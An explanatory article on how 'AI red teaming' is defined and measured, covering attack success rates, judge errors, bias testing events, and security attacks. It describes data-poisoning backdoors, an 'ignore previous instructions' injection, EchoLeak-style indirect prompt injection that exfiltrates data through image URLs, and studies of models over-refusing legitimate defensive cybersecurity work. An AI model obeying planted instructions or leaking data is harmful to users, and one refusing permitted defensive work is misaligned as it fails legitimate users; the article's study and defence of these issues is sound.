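Crowdworkers can't judge some harms. A person who knows no chemistry, for example, can't tell whether a recipe for a drug would work. OpenAI instead used outside experts to test GPT-4, and began recruiting them in August 2022. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in 2023, is an early example of a system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's risks, tests and safeguards. It puts the number of experts at more than 50, while the Frontier Model Forum counts 41. Their fields ranged from chemistry, nuclear risk and cybersecurity to law, education and healthcare.

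The experts tested early versions of GPT-4 with few safeguards, and later ones with safeguards still in development. They described risks rather than producing a success rate, and OpenAI then studied those risks and tried to reduce them before another round of testing. OpenAI acknowledged that the exercise was not comprehensive. It also warned that the experts' backgrounds probably influenced the risks they looked for, since most had advanced degrees or industry experience, and ties to English-speaking Western countries.

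OpenAI also ran tests to measure how often GPT-4 produced forbidden content. It tested successive versions of the model with prompts meant to draw out hate speech, self-harm advice and similar content, and had classifiers and people check the answers. The system card lists these tests as quantitative evaluations, separate from the red teaming. In a footnote, OpenAI admitted that the term "red team" was causing confusion and could give false assurance. It was working on clearer terminology, but kept the term in the card because it had used that term with the experts.

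### Counting the attempts

Many researchers now summarise a test with an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden result under a stated scoring rule. If testers attempt 200 forbidden tasks and the model helps with 30, the rate is 15%. But *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that an "attempt" is usually a goal, such as getting instructions for a phishing website, and testers may send hundreds of messages for one goal. If a single successful message is enough to count the goal as achieved, testers can raise the rate by sending more messages.

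Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving a forbidden answer each time it receives a certain request. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one forbidden answer in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − 0.01)ᵏ, which is about 40% for 50 tries and about 98% for 392.

A published comparison of two jailbreak methods reported a success rate of 89% for one and 31% for the other, GCG, which searches for a string of odd characters to add to a request. The researchers collected 392 replies per goal for the first method (eight under each of 49 settings) but only one per goal for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that these success rates can't show which method is better.

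In one experiment, researchers sent 160 requests to Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. They sent each request 50 times without a jailbreak, at a setting that makes replies more varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 31% when it sent the same requests once, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but repeating the requests without a jailbreak did almost as well as the best jailbreak method and better than most of the 17.

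A single-try success rate is a reasonable measure of what an ordinary user might see. The rate after many tries is more realistic for an attacker who can have a program send the same request all night. Wallace and colleagues report this second kind of rate for GPT-Red. They count a scenario as a success if at least one attack works, and the rate rises as the attacker gets more tries.

### Choosing the scoring rule

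Even with the same number of tries, the success rate depends on how the replies are scored. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) used eight methods from published research to score 1,040 replies that two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, had given under the same kind of attack. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the method and the model. When one of the researchers labelled the replies by hand, the rates were 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3.

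Some of the scorers gave different results because they used different criteria for a successful attack. The simplest method searches for refusal phrases and counts every other reply as a success. In one illustration, a model asked for fake news writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. This method counts that reply as a successful attack. Other differences were errors, such as when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

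The choice of scorer could also change which model looked more vulnerable. Under one classifier it was Llama 2 (4.4% against 1.9%), while under OpenAI's tool it was Llama 3 (7.7% against 3.5%). Hand labels showed little difference between the two, though they came from one person. When a judge rated harm from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 and above counted as successes and 1.3% if only 5s did. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five had developed their own.

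Using the same judge for every model does not fully solve the problem, because a judge can make different mistakes with different models. The expected measured success rate is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, multiplied by the true success rate, plus the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successful, multiplied by the true failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two models both succeed for half of all goals, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies. If the judge recognises 76% of successful attacks on model A and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones, while the figures for model B are 90% and 30%, the measured success rate is 46% for model A and 60% for model B, although the models are equally safe.

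Another problem may be that some of the requests are harmless. The 160 requests in the Llama 2 experiment were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found only one clear violation. Part of the 83% success rate in their own experiment may therefore come from a model correctly answering harmless questions.

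### When refusing is the failure

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless. In cybersecurity, it would mostly fail developers, students and defenders. For example, attackers use port scanners to find a way into a network, but security teams use the same tools to find open ports and close them.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, also from Scale AI, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 real examples from a student cyber-defence contest and described a tendency for models to refuse authorised defensive work when its wording resembles that of an attack. The wording around a request can also matter. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which three leading models refused a request, then accepted one for identical actions with a different preamble.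 The paper proposes judging requests by their content, including how much they would help an attacker and how often legitimate users need the same thing.

In Scale's method, graders score the request and the response separately. They judge how harmful the request is before they see the response, because a harmless response can make a malicious request look innocent. They then judge how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user given working attack code only needs to find a target, whereas a user given an explanation must also write the code.

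The two scores together determine how serious a finding is. If a model writes a working scanner, the finding is medium if the user asked to check their own code and critical if the user named a victim. Scale also writes four versions of each topic to check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises, and it counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

In September 2026, Scale tested six models on 1,849 human-written cyber-misuse prompts. The worst performer, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. Every leading closed model did so on under 16%, and the best two on under 1%.

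These percentages come from a simpler rule than the two-score method. A language model acting as judge marked a reply as a violation if it served an attack and was specific enough to act on. The rates don't count unnecessary refusals, so the best two models may be very good at telling attackers from defenders, or they may just refuse a lot. Each prompt was a single message, although Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as coding agents, which write and run programs, because attackers use them that way. Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, businesses and public bodies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need it.

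### Can the model do it, or will it?

Getting past a guardrail shows that the guardrail can fail, but not that the answer would help a criminal. When Wan and colleagues labelled replies about weapons or hacking, they counted a set of instructions as a success even if it would not have worked. That rule makes sense for testing whether the model refuses, but not for testing whether it knows how to build a weapon.

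A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, including dangerous tasks, whether or not its safeguards would allow it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends also measuring how much risk the model adds to the tools that an attacker already has. Safeguards interfere with these measurements. For example, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude Fable 5 performed much like an older model, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. This was because Fable's safeguards detected those tasks and passed them to Opus 4.8, so anyone who tested only Fable would mostly have measured the older model's skill.

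The two kinds of test are easy to confuse because people use one name for both. In December 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on AI testing for people from universities, government and companies. In its account, CSET writes that the terms red teaming and capability elicitation (finding out what a model can do) are "often used interchangeably". CSET suggests that a test of guardrails should perhaps always include an unguarded version of the model for comparison.

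The Frontier Model Forum defines red teaming broadly, as any structured process of probing AI systems and products for "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". By that definition, measuring a model's knowledge of viruses, coaxing it into hate speech and breaking into the servers that run it are all red teaming. The Forum wanted to describe the range of work its members were calling red teaming, and a narrower definition would have left some of it out. Its four case studies differ a good deal, even though none describes a break-in to the computers behind a model.

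Two of those case studies involved testing with some safeguards deliberately removed. Before launching Bing Chat, Microsoft had more than 20 specialists explore GPT-4 without any Microsoft safeguards, and later had more than 50 attack the finished application with safeguards in place. Microsoft concluded that it needed the first round to learn what the model might do and the second to learn what users could get from the product.

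The other case is Anthropic's 2023 work on biological weapons risks, which took more than 150 hours of leading experts' time. Anthropic taught the experts to jailbreak its models and gave them an interface without the monitoring and enforcement it uses for the public. It called this red teaming, but the jailbreaks were mainly a way to find out whether the models knew enough to help someone cause harm. OpenAI's expert red teaming of GPT-4 had also included a capability evaluation, in which the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, examined whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help.

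SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes outside testing of several configurations of an OpenAI model in late 2026. One had no biological safeguards, another kept the model's trained refusals but not the separate classifiers that check conversations, and others had the full set of safeguards that customers would get. In a test about evading biological screening, the model refused every request with the full set, but an early version rarely refused with the classifiers off. The classifiers had hidden how little the model's own training did to stop such requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused them all.

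### What the 2026 system cards call red teaming

Leading developers now usually report capabilities and safeguards separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks and prompt injection in its chapter on robustness, and dangerous capabilities in its chapter on preparedness. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has separate headings for capabilities and safeguards. Mowshowitz's commentary on that card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), lists jailbreak robustness among the safeguards, within the broader chapter on preparedness.

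OpenAI mostly uses "red teaming" for these models to mean looking for jailbreaks. Outside testers, OpenAI's own staff and its attacker models all search for them, and OpenAI then tries to fix what they find. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal rate doesn't convert exactly into an attack success rate, because a model can fail to refuse and still give a useless answer.

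Anthropic separates the question of what a model can do from the question of how well its safeguards work by releasing one model in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Fable as the version for general use and Mythos as the version for vetted users, with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic assessed dangerous capabilities on Mythos and judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. For Fable, it reported on the safeguards and had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. A reader who saw only one of these findings would have a very incomplete idea of the underlying model's risk. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions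 released in November.

In its June 2026 card, Anthropic used "red-teaming" for internal and external attempts to break Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and listed its evaluations of cyber skill separately. But in its rules on what those safeguards should block, Anthropic used the term in the older security sense. It listed "red teaming" with hacking and penetration testing among the high-risk activities it expected Fable 5 to block until the company had better ways to limit access to people with a legitimate reason. The safeguards could therefore block a security tester's request for help with a red-team exercise.

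## Does a test for bias need an adversary?

Bias testing means checking whether a system treats groups of people differently or repeats stereotypes about them. It does not need an adversary, because people can get a biased answer without trying to provoke one. Even so, some of the best-known public tests of AI models have rewarded participants for attacking the model. Specialists disagree about whether a test without an attacker is red teaming.

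### Comparing how a model treats groups

Suppose an employer uses a language model to choose which job applicants to interview. A tester can submit each of 1,000 CVs twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and change nothing else. Any consistent difference in the results must then come from the name.

Say the model picks 420 of the men and 370 of the women. In 330 pairs it picks both versions, in 540 it picks neither, in 90 it picks only the man, and in 40 it picks only the woman. If the name made no difference, the last 130 pairs would split roughly in half, and a split as uneven as 90 to 40 would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Yet every one of the model's replies might be polite and well argued, so a tester looking for forbidden outputs would have nothing to report.

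Matched inputs work best when the outcomes are easy to compare, such as a score or a yes-or-no answer. They reveal only the differences the tester thought to look for. A name changed to indicate a person's sex can also suggest their age or class.

To test stories and pictures for bias, a tester can request them without specifying a group and see what the model fills in. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute Data & Society and the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, describes one such experiment. A researcher asked four AI tools, fifty times each, for a short story about two people who fall in love, then studied the assumptions about the couple in the stories.

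Showing every group equally often is not always the right goal. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers of several races. Most people took this to be a side effect of a hidden step that added diversity to users' requests so that pictures of chief executives, for example, would not all show white men. The pictures of soldiers would have passed a test that only counted how often each group appeared.

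Testers also need to know which stereotypes exist. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a widely used set of test questions, covers nine kinds of bias found in English-speaking American society. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes workshops where experts from nine Asian countries used BBQ as a starting point. The Indian participants ranked caste as their first concern, and participants from five countries put prejudice about regions of their own country in their top three. BBQ has no category for caste or region. It does have one for age, but the Vietnamese participants were worried about prejudice against the young. A translation of BBQ would have missed much of what these experts thought most important.

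### The attacker and the ordinary user

IMDA told its testers to behave like ordinary users and gave them an example of a wrong prompt and a right one. In the wrong prompt, the user asks for a story about a Japanese woman who fails at work because women are less capable than men. In the right one, the user mentions a new colleague, Nabiki, who may soon be pregnant. The user doubts that the firm should keep her and asks how to raise this with the boss.

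The first prompt supplies the prejudice, so if a model writes the story, that shows its guardrails are weak, but not that it would have brought up the idea on its own. With the second prompt, a model that helps make the case against Nabiki has given bad advice to someone who could easily be a real customer. That prompt is still leading, though, because the user has already suggested getting rid of her.

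Harmless wording can also produce a harmful result. In 2023, participants in a public contest called Adversarial Nibbler searched for safe-looking requests that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. Singh and colleagues report that a request for people eating fried chicken and watermelon produced racist stereotypes of Black people. A filter for offensive words would have let that request through, and an ordinary user could have typed it without meaning to provoke a harmful image.

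A successful attack shows that a failure is possible. To protect ordinary users, a developer also needs to know how often they will encounter that failure, which a collection of successful attacks doesn't show. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) recommends red teaming to find failures and field testing, which studies regular use, to measure how widespread they are. An auditor interviewed by Singh and colleagues went further, arguing that if nobody asks a model for pictures of nurses, it doesn't matter that the model draws them all as white women. That is a reasonable way to set priorities after release, but before release a developer can only guess what people will ask for.

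### DEF CON in 2023 and 2024

In August 2023, volunteers tested language models at DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference. Three organisations, AI Village, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI, ran the Generative AI Red Team event with White House support, and eight developers provided models. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), an essay by four Microsoft researchers, puts the number of volunteers at more than 2,000. Some were security consultants or doctoral students, but the organisers also made room for beginners, including children who could not program.

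The organisers gave participants 21 kinds of failure to look for, including bias, and scored the event like a capture-the-flag contest, in which competitors earn points for each challenge they solve. According to CSET, the tasks ranged from getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem to getting it to reveal a fake credit card number. A pupil doing homework could come across a wrong answer by accident, whereas someone who extracts a card number is usually trying to get it. The organisers later published a dataset of conversations from the event, which became the basis for a 2024 programme that paid people to find bias.

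CSET reported the criticism that this kind of prompting is closer to stress testing, in which testers run software under unusual or extreme conditions to see whether it fails. The participants did not break into a network or steal a model, and their method would not work on the many AI systems that don't take written requests. CSET added that even some of the organisers had acknowledged their use of "AI red-teaming" was ambiguous. CSET thought the contest had educated the public well, and hoped that a later one would include actual hacking.

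The 2024 event was stricter, but it still relied on prompts. According to CSET (2024), participants all tested a single model and reported flaws, defined as behaviour that significantly violated the model card, a document describing how the model and its guardrails were supposed to behave. Participants had to show statistically that their prompts were likely to produce bad replies, whereas one bad reply had been enough before. Judges worked through the weekend to assess every report by hand.

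CSET, one of whose researchers won the contest, called the new format a step in the right direction. The format made the reports more reliable and gave the judges a written standard, the model card. But developers normally write their own model cards, so this standard favours developers that promise little. For example, if a card did not mention caste, a participant who found prejudice about caste might have struggled to show that it was a flaw.

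CSET concluded from its conversations at the conference that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for adversarial testing with prompts. Most attendees with a cybersecurity background still associated "red-teaming" with breaking into networks.

### Singapore's two challenges

IMDA and Humane Intelligence held their first challenge in November and December 2024. For the main event, 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore from nine countries. They tested four models, whose names the organisers hid, in English and in the languages of the region. They flagged 2,209 replies as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online, and the annotators accepted 1,887 of their 3,104 submissions. The annotators rejected about 40% of the submissions both in Singapore and online, so the totals depend heavily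 on their judgement.

Questions about positive traits worked particularly well. Testers got biased answers by asking which Chinese city was the richest or which South Korean province had the prettiest people. Guardrails against insults are unlikely to catch such questions, and a tester who thinks like an attacker may not think to ask them.

IMDA concluded that cultural bias was "not uncommon in everyday use". The testers acted as everyday users, but they were looking for bias and earned points for finding it. The number of successes also can't show how common bias is without the number of attempts.

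The scoring rules influenced other results too. At the main event, 86.1% of the successes took only one prompt, but IMDA had limited testers to three and gave the most points for using one. It did this to turn the results into a benchmark of single questions. Prompts in regional languages made up 69.4% of successes. This may mean that guardrails are weaker in those languages, but IMDA acknowledges that the testers' language skills affected the figure and describes its findings as indicative.

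Humane Intelligence also ran a public exercise in the United States that autumn, as a pilot for a NIST programme to assess AI risks. Anyone living in the country could join, and 457 people enrolled. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), participants tried to get as many violations as possible out of three models. Within a few months, the same non-profit had helped run two exercises that it called red teaming, one that told people to avoid attacking the models and another that encouraged them to attack.

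Singapore's next challenge kept the same name but changed its subject to data extraction. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that IMDA held it in January 2026 and worked on it with a private security company, Terra Systems. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes seven capture-the-flag challenges in which more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps. Some succeeded by claiming to be the app's owner, or by proposing a game in which each side revealed its secret. One participant needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to get the data in English, but got it from the same app with one simple question in Khmer.

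The 2026 challenge was AI security red teaming, and it did need an adversary. It was also much easier to score, since the only question was whether a participant had the flag. It did not repeat Singapore's test for bias, although its name could suggest that, so the two sets of results can't be compared.

### Must red teaming be adversarial?

The argument for including an adversary is that simulating an attacker gives a test a threat model, without which it is hard to say how red teaming differs from other testing. Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants, mostly in 2023, and found that many security specialists felt strongly about this. One said that much of what AI developers called red teaming was "just scanning for normal things that should have been done prior to release". Another interviewee, an AI governance expert, complained that companies were recruiting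 testers with no relevant training and asked why anyone should trust their results.

Some people outside security also want to limit the term "red teaming" to attacks. A practitioner who worked on responsible AI at a technology company disliked using the term for content tests because "it does cast our users as the adversary". If a company sees every user who gets a racist picture as an attacker, it may blame them for a fault in its product.

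Singh and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that AI red teaming doesn't have to involve attacks, because the term now covers work on harms to ordinary users as well as security. They also point out that older kinds of red teaming included alternative analysis, which doesn't require an enemy. In their view, all these kinds involve critical thinking.

They also argue that the public can find problems that specialists miss. At DEF CON in 2023, a community college student asked a model about her small home town in India and got only a general answer. At an event in Greenwood, a district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, a model could not answer questions about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black neighbourhood in Georgia that now lies under a reservoir. An attacker would have little reason to ask about either place, and most specialists would not know whether the answers were right. One cybersecurity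 practitioner, a middle-aged white man, admitted that he was very hard to offend and did not know how to set guardrails that would suit everyone.

These examples show what outsiders can notice, but not how many of those problems a specialist team would have found in the same model. Singapore's workshops are better evidence because their results can be compared with an existing benchmark, and the experts named whole categories of prejudice that the benchmark lacked. Most of those participants were specialists in languages and cultures rather than in AI, so the case for including such specialists is stronger than the case for inviting just anyone.

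The two sides agree more than their argument over the word suggests. The security practitioner who complained about scanning also said that a red-teamer's job was to tell a client it needed a risk assessment rather than to attack models. Singh and colleagues likewise think that prompting alone is too narrow, because it leaves out the organisation that built the model and the conditions in which people use it. Neither would be satisfied if people only typed questions into a chatbot, whether or not they pretended to be hostile.

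Gillespie and colleagues define red teaming as methodically probing a system as an adversary would. They say that ordinary feedback, such as clicking a thumbs-down button, does not strictly count because it isn't necessarily adversarial. But they use the idea of an adversary loosely, since their examples of red-team work include posing as a harmless user, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who asks for dieting advice. A security specialist could reasonably object that nobody in that test is playing an attacker.

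### Who decides what counts as harm?

People can easily agree that a model should not leak a card number, but fairness is harder to agree on. Feffer and colleagues class it as a risk whose definition and danger are both disputed. Somebody still has to decide which replies count as biased, and Gillespie and colleagues point out that AI companies rarely explain how they decide.

They compare this with the early years of social media, when companies relied on their own employees to recognise harmful posts. Those employees often underestimated the harm to women and to ethnic and sexual minorities. The comparison is plausible, since the kinds of harm are much the same and the companies again began with their own staff. But the essay draws on the researchers' earlier work rather than a new study, so it does not measure how often AI red teams make the same mistake.

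An organiser can give testers a list of harms or let them use their own judgement. With a list, the organiser can check that testers have covered every harm on it. But a practitioner told Singh and colleagues that testers tend to rely on the list even when encouraged to look further. Another objected that telling crowdworkers what to consider harmful "erases their own values", which defeats the purpose of recruiting people from different backgrounds. Letting testers use their own judgement preserves those values but leaves gaps. For example, none of Anthropic's crowdworkers asked for harmful code.

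In Singapore, experts from each country chose the categories before the testing began, so the list came from people who knew the culture. At the main event, each country had one appointed annotator for its own language, and IMDA's associates scored the English replies. The results still depended on judgement, since a different annotator might have counted different replies as biased.

Testing for prejudice can also be hard on the people it is meant to protect. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes a study in which 20 graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul tested language models for harmful behaviour. The participants had experienced the stereotype attached to such universities, which are known by the derogatory term *jibangdae*. That experience helps a tester recognise a subtle insult but may also make it more painful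 to read. *Going PLACES* (2026) applies local, participatory testing to image generators in the Global South.

Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can become exploitative, especially when the work is unpaid. They also doubt that organisers can tell when testers have been harmed. The organisers of the 2023 DEF CON event had therapists on call and, when nobody used them, took this as a sign that the event was safe. Gillespie and colleagues reply that people who need help may not ask for it, for example because of stigma.

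A student who took part in that event told Singh and colleagues that she liked the idea of changing who had power over AI, but worried that the companies were mainly harvesting data. Singh and colleagues also object that public events let people judge only systems that developers have already built. Participants can report that a model repeats a stereotype about them, but they have no direct say in how the developer designs the model.

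## What do security teams mean by AI red teaming?

AI security red teaming means attacking an AI model or the software around it to steal data, gain access or cause unauthorised actions. Security teams usually shorten this to "AI red teaming". Some attack the model itself, while others attack an application built on a model, such as a customer-service chatbot that can look up orders. The term can also mean using AI to attack ordinary networks, which may contain no AI themselves.

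In *AI Red Teaming Explained by AI Red Teamers*, written for HackerOne, Stephens describes a poll he ran on X to show how confused the term had become. Stephens runs a security consultancy, and HackerOne has independent hackers test its clients' systems. The respondents were split, and he concluded that the results "don't solve anything". Because respondents chose whether to take part, the poll is evidence that people disagree but not of how common each view is.

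Stephens then talked to the hacker Rez0, whom Sherrets identifies in *Recap* as Joseph Thacker. Thacker was uneasy about the poll results. He thinks specialists who talk about AI red teaming typically mean attacking real applications that have AI features. Stephens adds that the term does not cover hacking with AI tools or checking whether a model on its own will say bad things. By that definition, the hunts for jailbreaks that OpenAI calls red teaming are safety research. Stephens writes that the experts all seem to agree on this, but Microsoft and NVIDIA define the term more broadly.

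### Attacking the model

Google's AI Red Team published a list of attacks on AI systems in July 2023. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) illustrates several of them with a model that grades students' essays. In a data poisoning attack, a student with access to the training data adds the word "Serendipity" to all the essays with the best grade. The model learns to associate the word with good work, so the student only has to use it to get a high grade. A student with access to the model itself could achieve the same result by training it a little further, which would create a backdoor.

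An attacker can sometimes poison a model without access to a company's computers. Many models learn from public web pages, so an attacker can buy expired web addresses that a training set draws on and change the content there. Research at the time suggested that controlling 0.01% of the data could be enough to poison a model.

Other attacks extract information from the model. In one experiment that Fabian and Crisp describe, researchers had a language model generate a large amount of text, then picked out the passages it had probably memorised. They recovered several people's names, addresses and phone numbers, even though these had appeared only once in the training data. An attacker can also steal a model by sending it many questions and training an imitation on the answers.

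An attacker can alter a model's inputs without changing the model itself. For example, adding faint noise to a photograph can make a model mistake a stranger for a celebrity. Inputs that fool one model often fool others, so the attacker can develop them on a similar model and not touch the target until they are ready.

The simplest way to steal a model is to copy its file. An attacker might send a phishing email to one of the developer's engineers, then move through the network to someone with access to the file. Simulating this attack is a conventional red-team exercise with the model as the target, and a specialist in adversarial noise would be of little help.

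### How an email assistant can leak private data

Prompt injection is the attack security teams now discuss most. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one stretch of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from other text. In an example from Fabian and Crisp, a pupil gives a grammar checker a sentence with an added line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and answer "correct", and the model does so.

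The pupil in that example types the instruction directly. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the instruction in something that another person's assistant will read. The clearest difference from a jailbreak is that the user is the victim rather than the person trying to get around the rules.

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that answers questions about their emails and files. An outsider sends an employee a message that looks like ordinary business but contains instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asks about a project, the assistant searches the mailbox, retrieves the outsider's message along with some confidential documents, and follows the instructions. It puts private details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's email program requests that address to display the image, which sends the details to the attacker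 without the employee clicking on anything.

Researchers at Aim Security found a vulnerability of this kind, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) trace how the attack got past successive safeguards and call it the first known prompt injection to extract data from an AI product in general use. Nobody is known to have used it against customers, and Microsoft had fixed the vulnerability by May. The table sorts the faults by where they occurred.

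| Location | What went wrong | Could a test of the model alone find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It followed instructions in an email that it was only supposed to use as information | Yes, if the testers put instructions in documents |
| Permissions | The assistant could read whatever the employee could, and it handled an outsider's email together with internal files | No, because the model has no mailbox in such a test |
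| Surrounding software | One filter missed the hidden instructions, and another removed only links written in the usual way. The program loaded images automatically, and its list of approved sites included a service that would fetch other addresses | No, because none of this software is present |

A tester who has only the model can show it invented emails and count how often it obeys the instructions in them. Even a low rate is a risk, since an attacker can send many emails. But a model that obeyed every time would still have leaked nothing by this route if the email program had refused to load the image. Someone who scored the model's answer as text might also miss the problem, because the answer contains only a summary and an image, and the harm occurs when the email program loads the image.

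*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar attack, ShadowLeak, on a ChatGPT research tool connected to a user's Gmail account. Receiving an email, reading documents with permission, visiting a public web page and answering a question can each look legitimate on their own. The tool made its request from the provider's servers, so the user's company might have had no record of it. Without a record, the company's blue team would have had nothing to detect, so a red-team exercise could not have measured how quickly the team noticed the attack.

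Reddy and Gujral match each step of EchoLeak to controls in NIST's catalogue, including least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access it needs. A penetration tester would recognise most of the permission and software faults, but the fault in the model is harder to repair. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. If so, limiting what the assistant can read and where it can send data matters more than another improvement in how often the model refuses.

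### When AI is the attacker

In the remaining use of the term, AI carries out the attack. Fabian (2026), in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, advises red teams to build AI agents that simulate attacks on their own organisations' networks. A team can start by automating one part of an ordinary exercise, such as reconnaissance or lateral movement. It then automates another part with each exercise and eventually connects the parts with a program that coordinates the whole attack.

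The purpose is to prepare the blue team for criminals who use agents. Fabian expects such attackers to move so fast that they often reach their goal before an analyst has read the alert. Defenders also have to distinguish hostile agents from the ones their colleagues use for work. An exercise with a human attacker would not test the team on either problem very well.

Fabian concedes that there is little firm intelligence about what attackers are building, so these simulations are partly based on predictions, unlike adversary emulation. Such an exercise doesn't have to include the email assistant, so a company that asked for "AI red teaming" to find out whether its assistant leaks data could instead get a report on its passwords.

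### The AI red teams at Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA

Google's definition is the closest to the older security sense. Fabian and Crisp use "red teaming" to mean simulating a whole attack, with the team playing a particular attacker who has a particular goal. They call the search for individual prompts that produce bad results "adversarial testing" and leave it to the engineers who build the product. They intend red teaming to supplement that work.

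The team still described its job in much the same way in March 2026. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026), in *How Google Does It*, write that the "vast majority" of AI security issues appear only once a model is part of a product and able to act. The rules of engagement limit the team to systems that Google's parent company owns and manages. Team members may not bribe or threaten anyone, and they attack specially created accounts so that they never touch customers' data. They keep a detailed log, which the blue team uses afterwards to see what it missed. A separate Google group does red teaming for abusive content.

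Other parts of the company use the word less strictly. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its system for automatically probing Gemini's resistance to indirect prompt injection "automated red-teaming". Under Fabian and Crisp's definitions, that sounds more like adversarial testing.

Microsoft gives a single team, its AI Red Team, a much wider job. The team started in 2018 with conventional security flaws and inputs designed to fool older kinds of model, and it now also looks for hate speech, bias and bad advice. Its leader, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, told Microsoft's news site that security, responsible AI and AI safety are "different facets of the same coin".

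NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* also includes both kinds of work but gives them separate names. "Security red teaming" covers attacks on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a model or the system containing it. "Content-based red teaming" means manipulating a model into producing outputs that it shouldn't. People with a security background assess the results of security red teaming, while content-based red teaming normally needs help from ethicists, lawyers or other specialists. NVIDIA advises everyone to say which kind they mean, because different audiences make different assumptions.

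An earlier introduction from NVIDIA describes a team of security professionals and data scientists who assess ordinary technical flaws, weaknesses in models, and harm and abuse. The company prefers to keep these skills in the same team or neighbouring ones. It reports that its security people have co-authored academic papers and its data scientists have been credited with discovering software vulnerabilities.

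All three companies would count the attack on the email assistant as red teaming. They would probably disagree about testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to someone who is grieving. Microsoft's AI Red Team does this kind of testing. Google's would probably leave it to the group that handles content, and it would fit NVIDIA's definition only if the tester had manipulated the model.

### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

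*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public account of a corporate AI red team. By October 2024, Microsoft's team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, including both models and applications.

The team describes every finding in the same five parts. The *system* is the model or application under test, and the *actor* is the person the team is imitating. The *tactics, techniques and procedures* are the stages of the attack, the methods used at each stage, and the exact steps to repeat the attack. The *weakness* is the vulnerability that made the attack possible, and the *impact* is the resulting harm. The team labels the tactics and techniques where it can with entries from ATT&CK or ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI.

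Bullwinkel and colleagues apply this scheme to an assistant that summarises emails. The actor is a scammer who hides an instruction in an email to make the assistant display a malicious link. The weakness is that language models struggle to distinguish instructions from data. The impact depends on the link, which might steal the victim's data or install harmful software.

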